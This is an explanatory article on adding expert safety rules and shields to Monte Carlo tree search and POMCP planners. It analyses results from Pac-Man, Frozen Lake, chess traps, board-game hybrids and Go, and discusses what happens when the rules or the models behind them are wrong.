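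The critic in C-MCTS predicts the cost of the rest of the game, so it can account for costs beyond the tree. However, its training still depends on the planning horizon used to generate the training games. When Parthasarathy and colleagues used a short horizon, the critic learned the costs of a poor strategy, and the agent exceeded its limit after deployment. With a longer horizon, the agent could operate closer to the limit.

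## How does constrained search compare with unconstrained search in experiments?

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' 2020 Pac-Man study is the main comparison of tree search with and without hand-written rules. The program planned 10 steps ahead, with 100 iterations per move and 100 continuations per new node, and its selection rule looked 3 steps ahead. Each version played 100 games per setting. People also played and could slow the game down as much as they liked, so the comparison with them is about decisions rather than reflexes.

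| Setting | Player | Won | Lost | Drawn | Pellets eaten, of 25 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, 4 random ghosts | Plain search | 17% | 59% | 24% | 16.7 | −215 |
| | Selection rule | 25% | 54% | 21% | 17.8 | −146 |
| | Simulation rule | 71% | 29% | 0% | 22.1 | 292 |
| | Both rules | 85% | 15% | 0% | 23.4 | 469 |
| | Humans | 44% | 56% | 0% | 18.9 | 58 |
| Small grid, 1 directional and 3 random ghosts | Plain search | 11% | 85% | 4% | 14.9 | −340 |
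| | Selection rule | 16% | 82% | 2% | 15.3 | −291 |
| | Simulation rule | 27% | 70% | 3% | 17.1 | −147 |
| | Both rules | 33% | 66% | 1% | 17.8 | −92 |
| | Humans | 24% | 76% | 0% | 15.1 | −166 |
| Large grid, 4 random ghosts | Plain search | 1% | 10% | 89% | 14.9 | −183 |
| | Both rules | 95% | 5% | 0% | 24.1 | 517 |

With four random ghosts on the small grid, the two rules together raised the win rate from 17% to 85%, almost twice the human rate. Replacing one random ghost with a directional one lowered the win rate to 33%.

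### How much of this could be chance?

A win rate p measured over n games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For win rates of 17% and 25% over 100 games each, the standard errors are 3.8 and 4.3 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is 5.7. The measured gain from the selection rule is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +19, so this result alone doesn't show that the rule helped.

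The study contains four such comparisons, because the program played with and without the selection rule in each of two settings, both when the simulation rule was on and when it was off.

| Ghosts | Simulation rule | Wins without selection rule | Wins with it | Gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 17% | 25% | 8 | 5.7 |
| Random | Yes | 71% | 85% | 14 | 5.8 |
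| One directional | No | 11% | 16% | 5 | 4.8 |
| One directional | Yes | 27% | 33% | 6 | 6.5 |

The selection rule probably helped, though by much less than the simulation rule, whose gain of 54 points with random ghosts is far too large to be chance. Only one of the selection rule's four gains, the one of 14 points, is clear by itself. But all four are positive, and they average 8 points with a standard error of about 3. Chance would produce an average that large less than 1% of the time.

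Confirming a true gain of 8 points in a single setting would take about 400 games per version. Running that many would have been slow, because the plain search needed 200 seconds per move and an average game lasted about 170 moves, or more than nine hours. Chakraborty and colleagues give a more cautious formula that holds for any bounded reward. By that formula, 100 games are enough to estimate a win rate only to within 14 points at 95% confidence, and 738 games are enough to estimate it to within 5 points. They add that far fewer games are usually enough in practice.

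### Where the extra wins came from

The average game length and the number of steps per loss, calculated from the scores as before, show how dangerously each version played.

| Setting | Player | Average length | Steps per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, random ghosts | Plain search | 172 | About 290 |
| | Selection rule | 180 | About 330 |
| | Simulation rule | 139 | About 480 |
| | Both rules | 115 | About 770 |
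| | Humans | 71 | About 130 |
| Small grid, one directional ghost | Plain search | 119 | About 140 |
| | Both rules | 106 | About 160 |
| Large grid, random ghosts | Plain search | 286 | About 2,900 |
| | Both rules | 174 | About 3,500 |

Humans took more risks per step than any version of the program. They still won more often than the plain search because they cleared the maze quickly, which left the ghosts less time to catch them.

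On the large grid, it is even clearer that the extra wins had little to do with safety. The plain search lost only 10 games, and the drop to 5 with the rules could be due to chance. More often, the plain search ran out of time, which led to 89 draws. The rules turned nearly all of these draws into wins, although neither rule refers to food.

Noise in the plain search's estimates is a likely cause. Suppose a random player gets caught in 5% of the sampled continuations from some position. A capture loses 500 points, so the average of 100 continuations has a standard error of 500 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or about 11 points, which is more than a pellet is worth. If captures occur in 40% of continuations, as they easily can on the small grid, the error is about 24 points, and the estimates no longer show which way the food is. Discarding every continuation with a capture removes this noise, and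 the remaining differences come mostly from pellets and from the terminal rewards, which favour positions close to food. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also observed that the simulation rule made wins much faster.

The rules helped little against the directional ghost, lengthening the time between losses only from about 140 steps to 160. A three-step check gives little protection against a ghost that approaches from further away, and the filtered continuations may have hurt performance. The sampling tool UniGen draws unlikely ghost moves about as often as likely ones, so the chasing ghost behaved much like a random one in these continuations.

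### Comparisons at equal computing time

The version with both rules took about three times as long per move as the plain search. With the same time per move, the plain search built a tree about three times as large and won 26% of games instead of 17%. That increase could be due to chance, and 26% is still far below 85%.

A faster version with both rules used fewer iterations and continuations, took 5 seconds per move on an ordinary laptop, and won 76% of its games. The machines differ, so the times are not strictly comparable, but the rules clearly helped this program more than extra computing time did. All versions ran on a Python prototype, and a faster implementation could change how much time the solver takes relative to the search.

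In the plain search's random simulations, Pac-Man walks into ghosts that stand right next to him. Part of the jump from 17% to 71% may come from replacing this very poor simulated player with a better one. A few lines of code could also do that, without a solver or a filter, but Busatto-Gaston and colleagues did not test such a player, even in the equal-time test.

### The later run with an eight-step rule

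In his 2023 thesis, Chakraborty reports a second set of 100-game experiments on the small grid with four random ghosts. The program in these experiments kept only the moves with the highest eight-step safety score.

| Player | Won | Lost | Drawn | Pellets eaten, of 25 | Average score | Steps per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 8% | 87% | 5% | 12.9 | −384 | About 130 |
| Selection rule | 36% | 25% | 39% | 20.1 | 29 | About 910 |
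| Simulation rule | 55% | 44% | 1% | 19.6 | 154 | About 220 |
| Both rules | 90% | 9% | 1% | 24.4 | 512 | About 1,520 |

In this run, the selection rule prevented 62 of the 87 losses, but more than half of those games ended as draws because Pac-Man stayed alive without finding the remaining food. The simulation rule prevented fewer losses, but nearly all of those games became wins. The earlier comparison with the neural network started from the version that won 55%, whereas the fully unrestricted search won only 8%.

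Much more than the rule horizon h changed between the two runs, so we can't confidently credit the longer horizon with the difference.

| | 2020 run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule horizon h | 3 | 8 |
| Moves the rule keeps | Those that are certain to be safe | Those with the best chance of staying safe |
| If no move is certain to be safe | Keeps all moves | Keeps the safest |
| Where the rule applies | Throughout the tree | At the root |
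| Iterations per move | 100 | 40 |
| Continuations per new node | 100 | 20 |

The later program sampled at most 800 continuations per move, compared with up to 10,000 in 2020. The smaller budget probably explains why the plain search did worse, and it would also have weakened the versions with rules. Pruning only the root should also have hurt the later program, while the longer horizon and better fallback should have helped it. The final results, 85% and 90%, differ by 5 points with a standard error of 4.7, so it is uncertain whether the later program was better or worse overall.

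The results for the selection rule alone are more informative. In 2020 it reduced losses from 59 to 54, which could be chance, while in the later run it reduced them from 87 to 25. The newer rule was evidently much more protective, and some of that must come from its better fallback. To measure the effect of h, the program would have to apply the same safety score at the root, with the same budget, once with h = 3 and once with h = 8. The thesis doesn't include this experiment.

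### Why averages hide short forced losses

Tree search can miss a loss three steps away even when it looks ten steps ahead, and research on board games explains why. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied traps in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. They call a position a level-k trap for a player if the opponent can force a win within k half-moves, where a half-move is one move by one side. Like the quantifier test, this definition alternates "there is" and "for all", but with an opponent in place of chance.

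Suppose each side has 30 legal moves and the opponent must find the one right move each time. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves twice, so a random continuation contains the winning line once in 900 tries. The rate falls to once in 27,000 for level 5 and once in 810,000 for level 7. Nearly all the continuations miss the refutation, so their average barely reflects the trap. The search has to discover each winning reply inside its tree and then visit these replies often enough to outweigh the earlier misleading results.

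Such positions are common in chess. In 200 games between grandmasters, about 12% of positions after 47 half-moves contained a move into a shallow trap. Ramanujan and colleagues then gave UCT as many nodes as an exhaustive search needs to find the trap. The table shows UCT's estimates for four positions, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

| Level of the trap | Estimate for the move UCT preferred | Estimate for the losing move | Correct value of the losing move |
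|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 | −1 |

UCT scored the losing move lower each time, but by no more than 0.01 at levels 5 and 7. In another test, the search started inside the trap, so every iteration passed through it. With ten times as many nodes as the exhaustive search, UCT detected the level-3 trap, but its estimate for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15. It spent nearly 70% of its iterations deeper than the forced win, in lines a competent opponent would never allow.

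Nguyen and Ramanujan's results suggest that a check for forced losses would change nothing in many chess positions and be decisive in others. They found that positions 36 half-moves into a game fall mostly into two groups. In one, fewer than 10% of the alternatives to the best move throw away a won position, and in the other, more than 90% do.

In Pac-Man, the error instead comes from averaging over Pac-Man's own random moves. Averaging over the ghosts' moves is correct because they don't look for the best reply. Suppose that in a narrow corridor any player gets caught half the time, while at a crossing a careful player always escapes and a random player gets caught half the time. Random continuations give the two positions the same value, even though the crossing is safe for a careful player.

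The simulation rule makes both the corridor and the crossing look safe, while a selection rule that looks far enough ahead rejects only the corridor. This fits the results of both Pac-Man runs, in which the best version combined a filter that reduces noise with a check that detects the danger the filter hides.

### Exact lookahead inside a tree search

A program can also look for forced losses without an expert's rule. In *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids* (2015), Baier and Winands added short exhaustive searches to MCTS in four board games without chance. These searches used minimax, which assumes each side plays its best move, and scored only finished games, so they needed no knowledge of what makes a position good. Even without these searches, the program marked a move as a proven loss once it had found a winning reply.

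Each version of the program ran the short searches in one of three phases. During selection, it examined a node exhaustively once the node had reached a set number of visits. During simulation, it looked for an immediate win or loss before each move and otherwise moved at random. During backpropagation, it tried to extend a newly proven result further up the tree. The table shows how often the best version of each kind beat the unmodified program with one second per move. Most entries are based on 5,000 games and are accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

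| Game, from most traps to fewest | Selection | Simulation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the Lion (a small form of Japanese chess) | 76.8% | 94.8% | 73.1% |
| Breakthrough (a race to the far side of the board) | 67.3% | Below 50% | 60.6% |
| Connect-4 | 53.6% | 72.1% | 49.9% |
| Othello | 50.8% | 43.7% | 49.2% |

Lookahead during selection helps more in games with more traps, which are moves that lead to a forced loss. It brought no measurable gain in Othello, where forced losses appear only when the board is almost full. An expert considering a selection rule can likewise expect it to help a lot where traps are common and only slow the search where they are rare.

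The simulation column has no such order. In Breakthrough, even a one-step lookahead cut the number of simulations to about 16% and weakened play overall. When both sides had equal numbers of simulations instead of equal time, the same version won 67.6% of games. In the 2020 Pac-Man results, the simulation rule helped much more than the selection rule, but the Breakthrough results show that this ranking depends on the game and on how long each check takes.

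Lookahead in the simulations can weaken play even when its computing time is ignored. In Connect-4, a one-step lookahead won only 36.3% of games when both players ran the same number of simulations. Baier and Winands suggest how this can happen. Suppose a player has four moves, one of which wins. After each of the other three, the opponent has three replies, only one of which is good for the opponent. The position's correct value is 1, since the player can win. Random play gives an estimate of 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75. If the simulated opponent always finds the good reply while the player still chooses the first move at random, the estimate falls to 0.25. Improving only the opponent's play has moved the estimate further from the correct value, the same kind of imbalance that Silver and Tesauro described in Go.

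The lookahead remained useful with more thinking time. The clear differences between search with and without it mostly grew as the time per move increased from a quarter of a second to five seconds. In Catch the Lion, however, extra time did not increase the advantage of using lookahead in the simulations.

It is less certain that shallow traps explain the gains. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) describes an unsuccessful attempt to construct a Breakthrough position in which another mixture of minimax and MCTS owed its advantage to a trap. According to that paper, an efficient search that marks proven wins and losses already handles shallow traps in this game, even with random simulations. Exhaustive lookahead evidently still adds something, because Baier and Winands' unmodified program also marked proven wins and losses, yet it lost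 two thirds of its Breakthrough games to the version with lookahead during selection.

A check can also help by guiding the search instead of deleting moves. Baier and Winands's follow-up, *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations (Extended Abstract)*, covers games with a scoring function for unfinished positions. They used minimax to give each new node a starting estimate that steers the search towards promising moves. This was the strongest of their combinations in Othello, Breakthrough and Catch the Lion. Unlike a wrong deletion, a wrong estimate does no permanent harm.

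### How far plain search falls short on Frozen Lake

Exact methods can solve Frozen Lake, so unlike Pac-Man, it allows a direct measurement of how far unrestricted search falls short of the exact strategy. The exact strategy won 93% of games and plain MCTS won 77%. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on 1,000 random 10 by 10 grids, each with a wall around the edge and walls and holes scattered inside. Each method played 100 games per grid, or 100,000 in total, so chance can't explain the 16-point gap.

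The experiment tested no rule, but its results imply that even a perfect one could gain at most 16 percentage points on average, since the best strategy fails in the remaining 7% of games. A rule about holes might gain much less, because holes probably don't explain the whole gap between the search and the best strategy. The search planned 30 steps ahead, with 40 iterations per move and 10 random continuations per new node. A robot that walks at random for 30 steps ends up about five or six squares from where it started, if it doesn't fall into a hole first. When the target is on the far side of the grid, almost every continuation therefore earns 0, which gives the search little or no guidance on which way to move.

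A strict rule could also make the results worse. If every route to the target passes beside a hole, a robot that may never risk a fall will stay safe for all 1,000 steps but never arrive. This counts as a draw, which earns no more than a fall, so the best strategy accepts the risk. The many draws under the selection rule in Pac-Man are a milder form of the same trade-off.

### Newer comparisons and stronger baselines

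The Pac-Man and Frozen Lake searches date from 2020 to 2023 and estimated the value of each new node by continuing from it with random actions. Stronger programs use values learned from earlier games. In the scheduling experiments, a program that relied on learned values alone still missed hard deadlines, but it didn't search ahead.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) tested a shield on programs with learned values. They played a modified version of MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth before it can climb a hill. One program used SARSA, which learns the long-term value of each action from its own play. The shield raised its number of runs without a safety violation from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a second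 program, based on deep Q-learning, the shield improved both safety and the share of runs that reached the goal. These programs didn't use tree search either.

The largest recent comparison of tree search with learned values in games of chance is *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026). It covered eight two-player games, including backgammon, with 10 seconds per move and 14,400 matches for each algorithm. A new algorithm, Unbounded Expectiminimax, performed better on average than all the forms of MCTS tested, some of which used random continuations and others a learned evaluation.

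Like MCTS, the algorithm follows one promising line at a time and samples a single random outcome at each step. But it gives each position the value of the best move for the player to move, rather than the average result of its visits. A chance event gets the average of its outcomes, weighted by their known probabilities. If the opponent has one crushing reply, the position's value changes as soon as the search finds it, however many harmless replies came before. An unrestricted search can thus avoid some of the dilution that makes rules so valuable for UCT.

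Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also tested automatic pruning, in which the program stops exploring a move once it has worked out everything that can follow it. This suits their own algorithm, but it lowered the performance of MCTS by 25%, probably again because of the averaging. Suppose a position has one fully analysed move that wins 90% of the time and three uncertain moves that win 20%. If the search stops visiting the analysed move, the average for the position drifts towards 20%, although a player there would win 90% of the time. A hand-written selection rule doesn't cause this error as long as the program never plays the moves the rule removes.

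None of these experiments compares a tree search with learned values with and without an expert's rule. In Pac-Man, such a test could give considerably different results. A learned evaluation would replace the random continuations, so the simulation rule, which brought most of the extra wins in 2020, would have nothing to filter. The selection rule would still apply, and its benefit would depend on how many traps the learned values fail to reflect.

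## What happens when the rule or the model behind it is wrong?

In the Pac-Man experiments, the safety check and the game used the same list of possible ghost moves, and the rule covered the only event that could end a game badly. An expert writing rules for a real robot or vehicle can't count on either condition. The rule may miss a hazard or forbid something harmless, or the model behind it may omit something that can happen. These mistakes have different effects, and more search corrects only some of them.

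### A missing hazard, a needless ban and a missing outcome

Suppose Pac-Man is also captured when he and a ghost swap squares. The earlier formula misses this because it compares positions only at the same step. If a ghost is coming towards Pac-Man from the next square, the check allows him to walk into it. The search may still avoid this move, because the game's scoring includes the capture and the first sample of the move returns −500. The agent therefore relies on average scores as much as it would with no rule, but only for the hazard that the rule omits.

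A needless ban that breaks the optimality condition reduces the agent's reward however long it searches. It can also make the agent less safe. In the toy maze with six squares in a ring, moving to square 6 was the only move that kept Pac-Man safe for two steps. If an expert adds the rule "never enter square 6", the best remaining move is the dead end, with a 25% risk of capture. The program that keeps the moves with the best safety score would choose the dead end. In the 2020 program, no move would pass, so it would drop the whole rule, which happens to allow square 6 again.

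The third mistake is in the model. Ghosts can reverse in the toy maze, though not in the real game. Suppose the expert copies the real game's ban on reversing into the toy model, and the ghost on square 3 has just come from square 2. The model then contains only one path for the ghost, from 3 to 4 to 5, so all three of Pac-Man's moves pass the test. If he moves to square 2 and the ghost turns round, he is caught at once. When the search samples from the same faulty model, the ghost never turns round in the simulations, so neither the averages nor any number of extra iterations will reveal the danger.

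### Which mistakes a check survives

The quantifier test uses only the list of possible outcomes, so an expert can be badly wrong about how likely each outcome is without changing the result. The same errors can change the result of a check that compares a risk with a threshold. The table shows how Pac-Man's chance of surviving two steps in the toy maze depends on how likely the ghost is to move towards square 1 at each step.

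| Pac-Man's first move | Ghost approaches 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| To square 2 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Into the dead end | 99% | 75% | 19% |
| To square 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In every column, the quantifier test keeps only the move to square 6. A threshold check with a 10% risk limit and an estimate from the first column allows all three moves. If the ghost is actually a chaser that approaches 90% of the time, two of those moves have risks of 90% and 81%.

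If the model leaves out the ghost's turn, both checks fail, because a threshold check also calculates a risk of zero for every move. The effect depends on how often the omitted outcome occurs. If outcomes missing from the model have a total probability of at most ε at each step, the game stays within the model for h steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^h. If the ghost turns with probability 0.001 at each step, the guaranteed probability that Pac-Man stays safe falls from 100% to 99.7% over three steps and to 74% over all 300.

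An expert who is unsure whether an outcome is possible can therefore add it to the quantifier test's model without estimating its probability, but this makes the test stricter. In the toy maze, adding the turn removes two of the three moves. If an expert adds every conceivable outcome, the test may reject every move.

### Shields built from data

Where the probabilities matter but nobody knows them, a program can estimate them from recorded behaviour and allow for the error. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this for programs that learn from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out before deployment. Their shield gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For an action that the data contain N times, the margin on each side of the estimate is

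√( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N ),

where δ_T is the allowed chance of error, δ, divided by the number of transitions in the model. The program then assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges. It allows an action if, even so, the agent can still reach its target without entering a bad state with a probability above 1 − θ.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and a model has 64 states, with four actions per state and three possible outcomes per action, for a total of 768 transitions. One action led directly to disaster in 5% of its recorded uses, and its other outcomes are safe. Adding the margin to the observed rate gives the following.

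| Times the data contain the action | Margin | Risk the shield assumes | Allowed under a 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.0 points | 27.0% | No |
| 1,000 | 6.9 points | 11.9% | No |
| 10,000 | 2.2 points | 7.2% | Yes |

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows really meets the limit. The experiments used δ = 0.1, which gives 90% confidence in all the ranges together. About one dataset in ten could still produce a shield that allows an action that is too risky, and the theorem doesn't bound how risky that action could be.

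The limit applies to each move separately, so the total risk can grow well beyond θ, as with the caps described earlier. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. Where none did, the program kept the action closest to the limit and any others nearly as good, so the guarantee doesn't cover those states. A smaller problem is that the formula for the margin applies to observed frequencies, but the program centres its ranges on estimates that also include a prior guess, so the 90% isn't strictly proven for the program that ran.

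The method deals with wrong probabilities, and its most important condition is that the designer already knows which transitions exist. If a known outcome never appears in the data, the model still gives it a positive probability, which is better than a plain estimate of zero. But an outcome that the designer never listed has probability zero however much data there is.

In four test problems with 1,000 runs per setting, shielded learning did better than unshielded learning when data were scarce. In the largest problem, a 7 by 7 Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher on average than the average of all unshielded runs, at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded agent stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal. More data sometimes lowered the score of the shielded starting strategy, because the ranges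 narrowed and riskier actions fell below the fixed limit. None of these programs used tree search, although a search could use the same shield as a selection rule.

### Rules about what the agent believes

When the agent can't see the whole state, a rule such as "don't open the door with the tiger behind it" is useless, because the agent doesn't know which door that is. The rule has to refer to the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. POMCP, the version of Monte Carlo tree search for hidden states, represents the belief with a large sample of possible states, called particles. Each simulation draws one particle and treats it as the true state.

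An all-outcomes check is fragile here because it also misses the outcomes of any state absent from the sample. A state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is absent from a sample of 2,048 particles about 81% of the time, and from a sample of 32,768 about 4% of the time. Rules with probability thresholds are less sensitive to such gaps, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, split this job between the expert and recorded runs. Their first example is Tiger, a standard problem with two doors. One hides a treasure worth 10 points and the other a tiger that costs 100. The agent can also listen for 1 point, but it hears the tiger from the wrong side 15% of the time. The expert writes a template with blanks:

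- Listen when the probability of the treasure being on the right is at most x₁ and the probability of its being on the left is at most x₂.
- Open the right door when the treasure is there with probability at least x₃, and the left door when it is there with probability at least x₄.
- The two sides must have equal thresholds, and x₃ must be above 0.9.

A solver then fills in the blanks so that the rule agrees with as many recorded decisions as possible. It can ignore decisions that don't fit but must meet the requirements in the last line. In one case it set the thresholds at 0.847 for listening and 0.966 for opening. These make sense because the agent is about 85% sure after one growl and 97% sure after a second from the same side, so the rule amounts to waiting for the second growl.

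Before each real move, the shield compares the current belief with the rule and gives the search a list of allowed actions. If the list is empty, the agent takes a default action, such as listening. The restriction applies only to the first action of each simulation. After that, the simulation treats a single particle as the true state, so it has no belief to compare with the rule.

The shield also accepts beliefs that narrowly miss the rule, with a tolerance of 0.10 on a measure of distance between probability distributions. With two states, this lowers a 90% threshold to about 80%. In Tiger, any door-opening threshold between 85% and 97% would have fitted the sensible decisions equally well, and the solver selected the one closest to the recorded beliefs. If it had selected the lowest permitted value, just above 90%, the tolerance would have let the agent open a door after a single growl.

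### A sound rule in a faulty planner

The experiments tested these shields by deliberately impairing the planner. For three of the problems in the two studies, Mazzi and colleagues set the reward range too low, which makes POMCP explore too little and sometimes settle on bad actions. They recorded runs of the impaired planner, fitted the rule to those runs, and then ran the planner again with the shield.

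The later study is Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023), in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*. It covers Tiger and three larger problems:

- In velocity regulation, a robot chooses its speed along a path whose segments may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The rule limits when it may drive fast.
- In Battery, a robot has to reach its goal without running flat, and it reads its battery level through an unreliable sensor. The rule determines when it must recharge.
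- In Rocksample, the rover problem described earlier, the rule requires at least 80% confidence that a rock is good before the rover collects it. The fault here was too few simulations, because the reward range had little effect.

The table shows the average return over 1,000 runs in Tiger and 100 in the others. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

| Problem | Planner setting | No shield | Shield | Decisions the shield changed |
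|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Correct range (110) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Tiger | Range of 40 | −4.2 | 3.7 | 647 |
| Velocity regulation | Correct range (103) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| Velocity regulation | Range of 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| Velocity regulation | Range of 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |
| Battery | Correct range (60) | 46.8 | 48.8 | 6 |
| Battery | Range of 5 | 30.3 | 42.5 | 155 |
| Rocksample | 16,384 simulations | 13.0 | 13.1 | 15 |
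| Rocksample | 2,048 simulations | 8.8 | 10.3 | 237 |

In Tiger, the shield appears to repair the planner completely because its rule covers every action and is practically the best strategy, so the search cannot make mistakes. Velocity regulation is a better guide to larger problems because its rule concerns only fast driving, while the damaged planner also made mistakes at low and medium speed. With a range of 70, the shield nearly doubled the return, but it stayed far below that of an undamaged planner with no shield. The gain at a range of 50 could be due to chance.

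The shield can also reduce the amount of search needed. In Rocksample, 2,048 simulations with the shield did about as well as 4,096 without it, and took 2.4 seconds instead of 4.1.

A rule fitted to bad decisions can still correct them, in large part because of the requirements the expert has fixed. Bad decisions do lower the fitted thresholds, but not below the limits the expert set. In velocity regulation, the fitted rule lets the robot drive fast if it is confident enough that the segment is clear. The required confidence fell from 91% with the correct setting to 83% with a range of 50, at which 31 of 100 runs ended in failure. In Rocksample, the planners with the fewest simulations lowered the threshold to 80%, the lowest value the expert had permitted.

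### When the template is wrong

Fitting a rule to recorded runs can also expose an expert's mistake. Mazzi and colleagues describe a template that wrongly has the robot drive fast only when it is confident that the segment is heavily obstructed. The program then reports many decisions that don't fit the rule, such as driving fast when the robot is 99% sure that the way is clear. A faulty planner produces the same kind of report, so a person has to decide whether the template or the planner is wrong.

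Some errors don't show up this way. The 2023 version states risks explicitly, using collision probabilities from the simulator. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, the risk of driving fast is

0.028 · p₀ + 0.11 · p₁ + 0.25 · p₂,

and the expert requires this to stay below 5%. One fitted rule allows fast driving when p₀ is at least 0.910 or p₂ is at most 0.011. But the program checks the 5% limit only for the belief in which both thresholds hold exactly. A robot that is certain of light obstruction has p₂ = 0, so it meets the second condition and may drive fast with an 11% risk of collision, more than twice the limit. Using the risk formula itself as the rule would have closed this gap. Here the expert named the right hazard, and the "or" in the template let it back in.

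The Battery rule depends on the model in both of the ways described earlier. In the model, each segment uses one unit of charge with probability 80%. A robot with two units left and three segments to the next charging station gets there with probability 1 − 0.8² = 36%, since it fails only if the first two segments both use a unit. If the true rate is 90%, its chance is 19%, about half of what a rule based on risk would assume. A robot with three units is safe at either rate, unless a segment can sometimes use two units, which the model doesn't include.

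### Rules learned from runs

Templates require an expert who knows what form a good rule takes. Without one, a program can learn the whole rule from recorded runs by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) applies this method to planning with hidden states. Its learner looks for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples, because short rules are easier for people to read and correct.

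*Learning logic specifications for soft policy guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023) uses learned rules to steer the search towards promising actions without blocking the others. In Rocksample and Battery, rules learned on small versions of the task helped POMCP when it had few simulations, and they also helped in larger versions. *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2025) reports that learned rules did better than neural networks and about as well as the best handcrafted rules. In a form of Pac-Man with hidden information, the learned rules still worked on larger maps and against more aggressive ghosts.

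Templates are still better than rules learned from scratch when safety matters. According to Mazzi and colleagues, learning a rule from scratch takes far more data and offers no simple way to include a requirement such as "never more than a 5% risk". Because a learned rule describes what the planner usually did, it is a poor basis for forbidding actions, though it can reasonably suggest good ones.

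### Advice that fades with evidence

Go programmers worked out ways to use doubtful knowledge long before this. Chaslot, Winands and colleagues, in *Progressive Strategies for Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed two methods in which expert knowledge guides the search at first and then gives way to its results. Progressive bias adds a term to the UCT formula:

average(a) + C · √( ln N / n(a) ) + H(a) / (n(a) + 1).

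H(a) is the action's score based on expert knowledge (not the planning horizon), and n(a) is again the number of visits. The new term shrinks faster than the exploration bonus, so in the long run the search behaves like ordinary UCT.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expert gives a score of 10 to an action worth 0.3, while a better one is worth 0.6. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the bad action stays ahead until its expert bonus, 10/(n + 1) after n visits, falls below the 0.3 difference in value, which takes about 33 visits. That is a third of the 2020 Pac-Man program's budget for a move, but less than 0.2% of a search with 20,000 simulations.

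A wrong penalty is much harder to correct than a wrong bonus. If the expert gives a good action a score of −10, the penalty is still 5 after one visit, and it shrinks only with further visits to that action. With C = 1 and an average of 0.9 against 0.6 for the best rival, the search doesn't try the action again until the node has about four billion visits. If the expert had given the rivals bonuses instead, these would have faded as the search visited them, and the good action would have had its second visit after the node had a few dozen visits at most. Experts who want the search to be able to correct their mistakes should therefore use bonuses for the actions they favour rather than penalties for the ones they doubt.

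The other method, progressive unpruning (also called progressive widening), removes most actions at first and later restores them in order of their scores. Chaslot's thesis on Monte Carlo tree search gives the schedule for the Go program Mango. Mango starts with five moves at a node and restores the k-th when the node has more than 50 × 1.3^(k−5) visits. The tenth move returns after 186 visits, the twentieth after about 2,560 and the fortieth after about 486,000. With 20,000 simulations per move, Mango considered at most 27 moves at the root, out of 361 on an empty full-size board. A good move that the expert ranks fortieth would be restored eventually, but not within the simulations Mango runs before it has to play.

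Even so, both methods helped a great deal. Mango's knowledge came from hand-written features such as captures and from patterns in 2,000 professional games, and the move it ranked highest matched the professional's only 23% of the time. A hard rule that kept only this move would have removed the professional's move in the other 77% of positions. Using the same knowledge to guide the search raised the win rate against the program GNU Go from 33% to 62% on the 9 by 9 board. On the 19 by 19 board, Mango won none of its games without these methods, at most 5% with either one alone, and 48% with both.

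### What the search gives up by being able to recover

A fading bonus can't guarantee that the program never plays a dangerous action. If the averages favour that action after enough visits, the program plays it, which is right when the expert was wrong. But a few dozen samples can easily miss a rare capture, so the averages may also favour the action when the expert's warning was correct.

Soft advice suits Go because a bad hint can lose at most one game, and only the result of the game matters. For a vehicle, the reward may not reflect how bad a collision is, and then no amount of sampling will provide the evidence needed to judge an action. A hard rule makes more sense for a vehicle, provided the expert can list what may happen. The same search can include knowledge about which route is usually quickest as a bonus.

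Estimates of how much safety a soft rule loses, and how much a wrong hard rule worsens performance, still rest on examples and arithmetic. Mazzi and colleagues damaged the planner but kept sensible templates, and the Go experiments compared good advice with no advice. Neither tested the same wrong rule as a prohibition in one search and as a hint in another.
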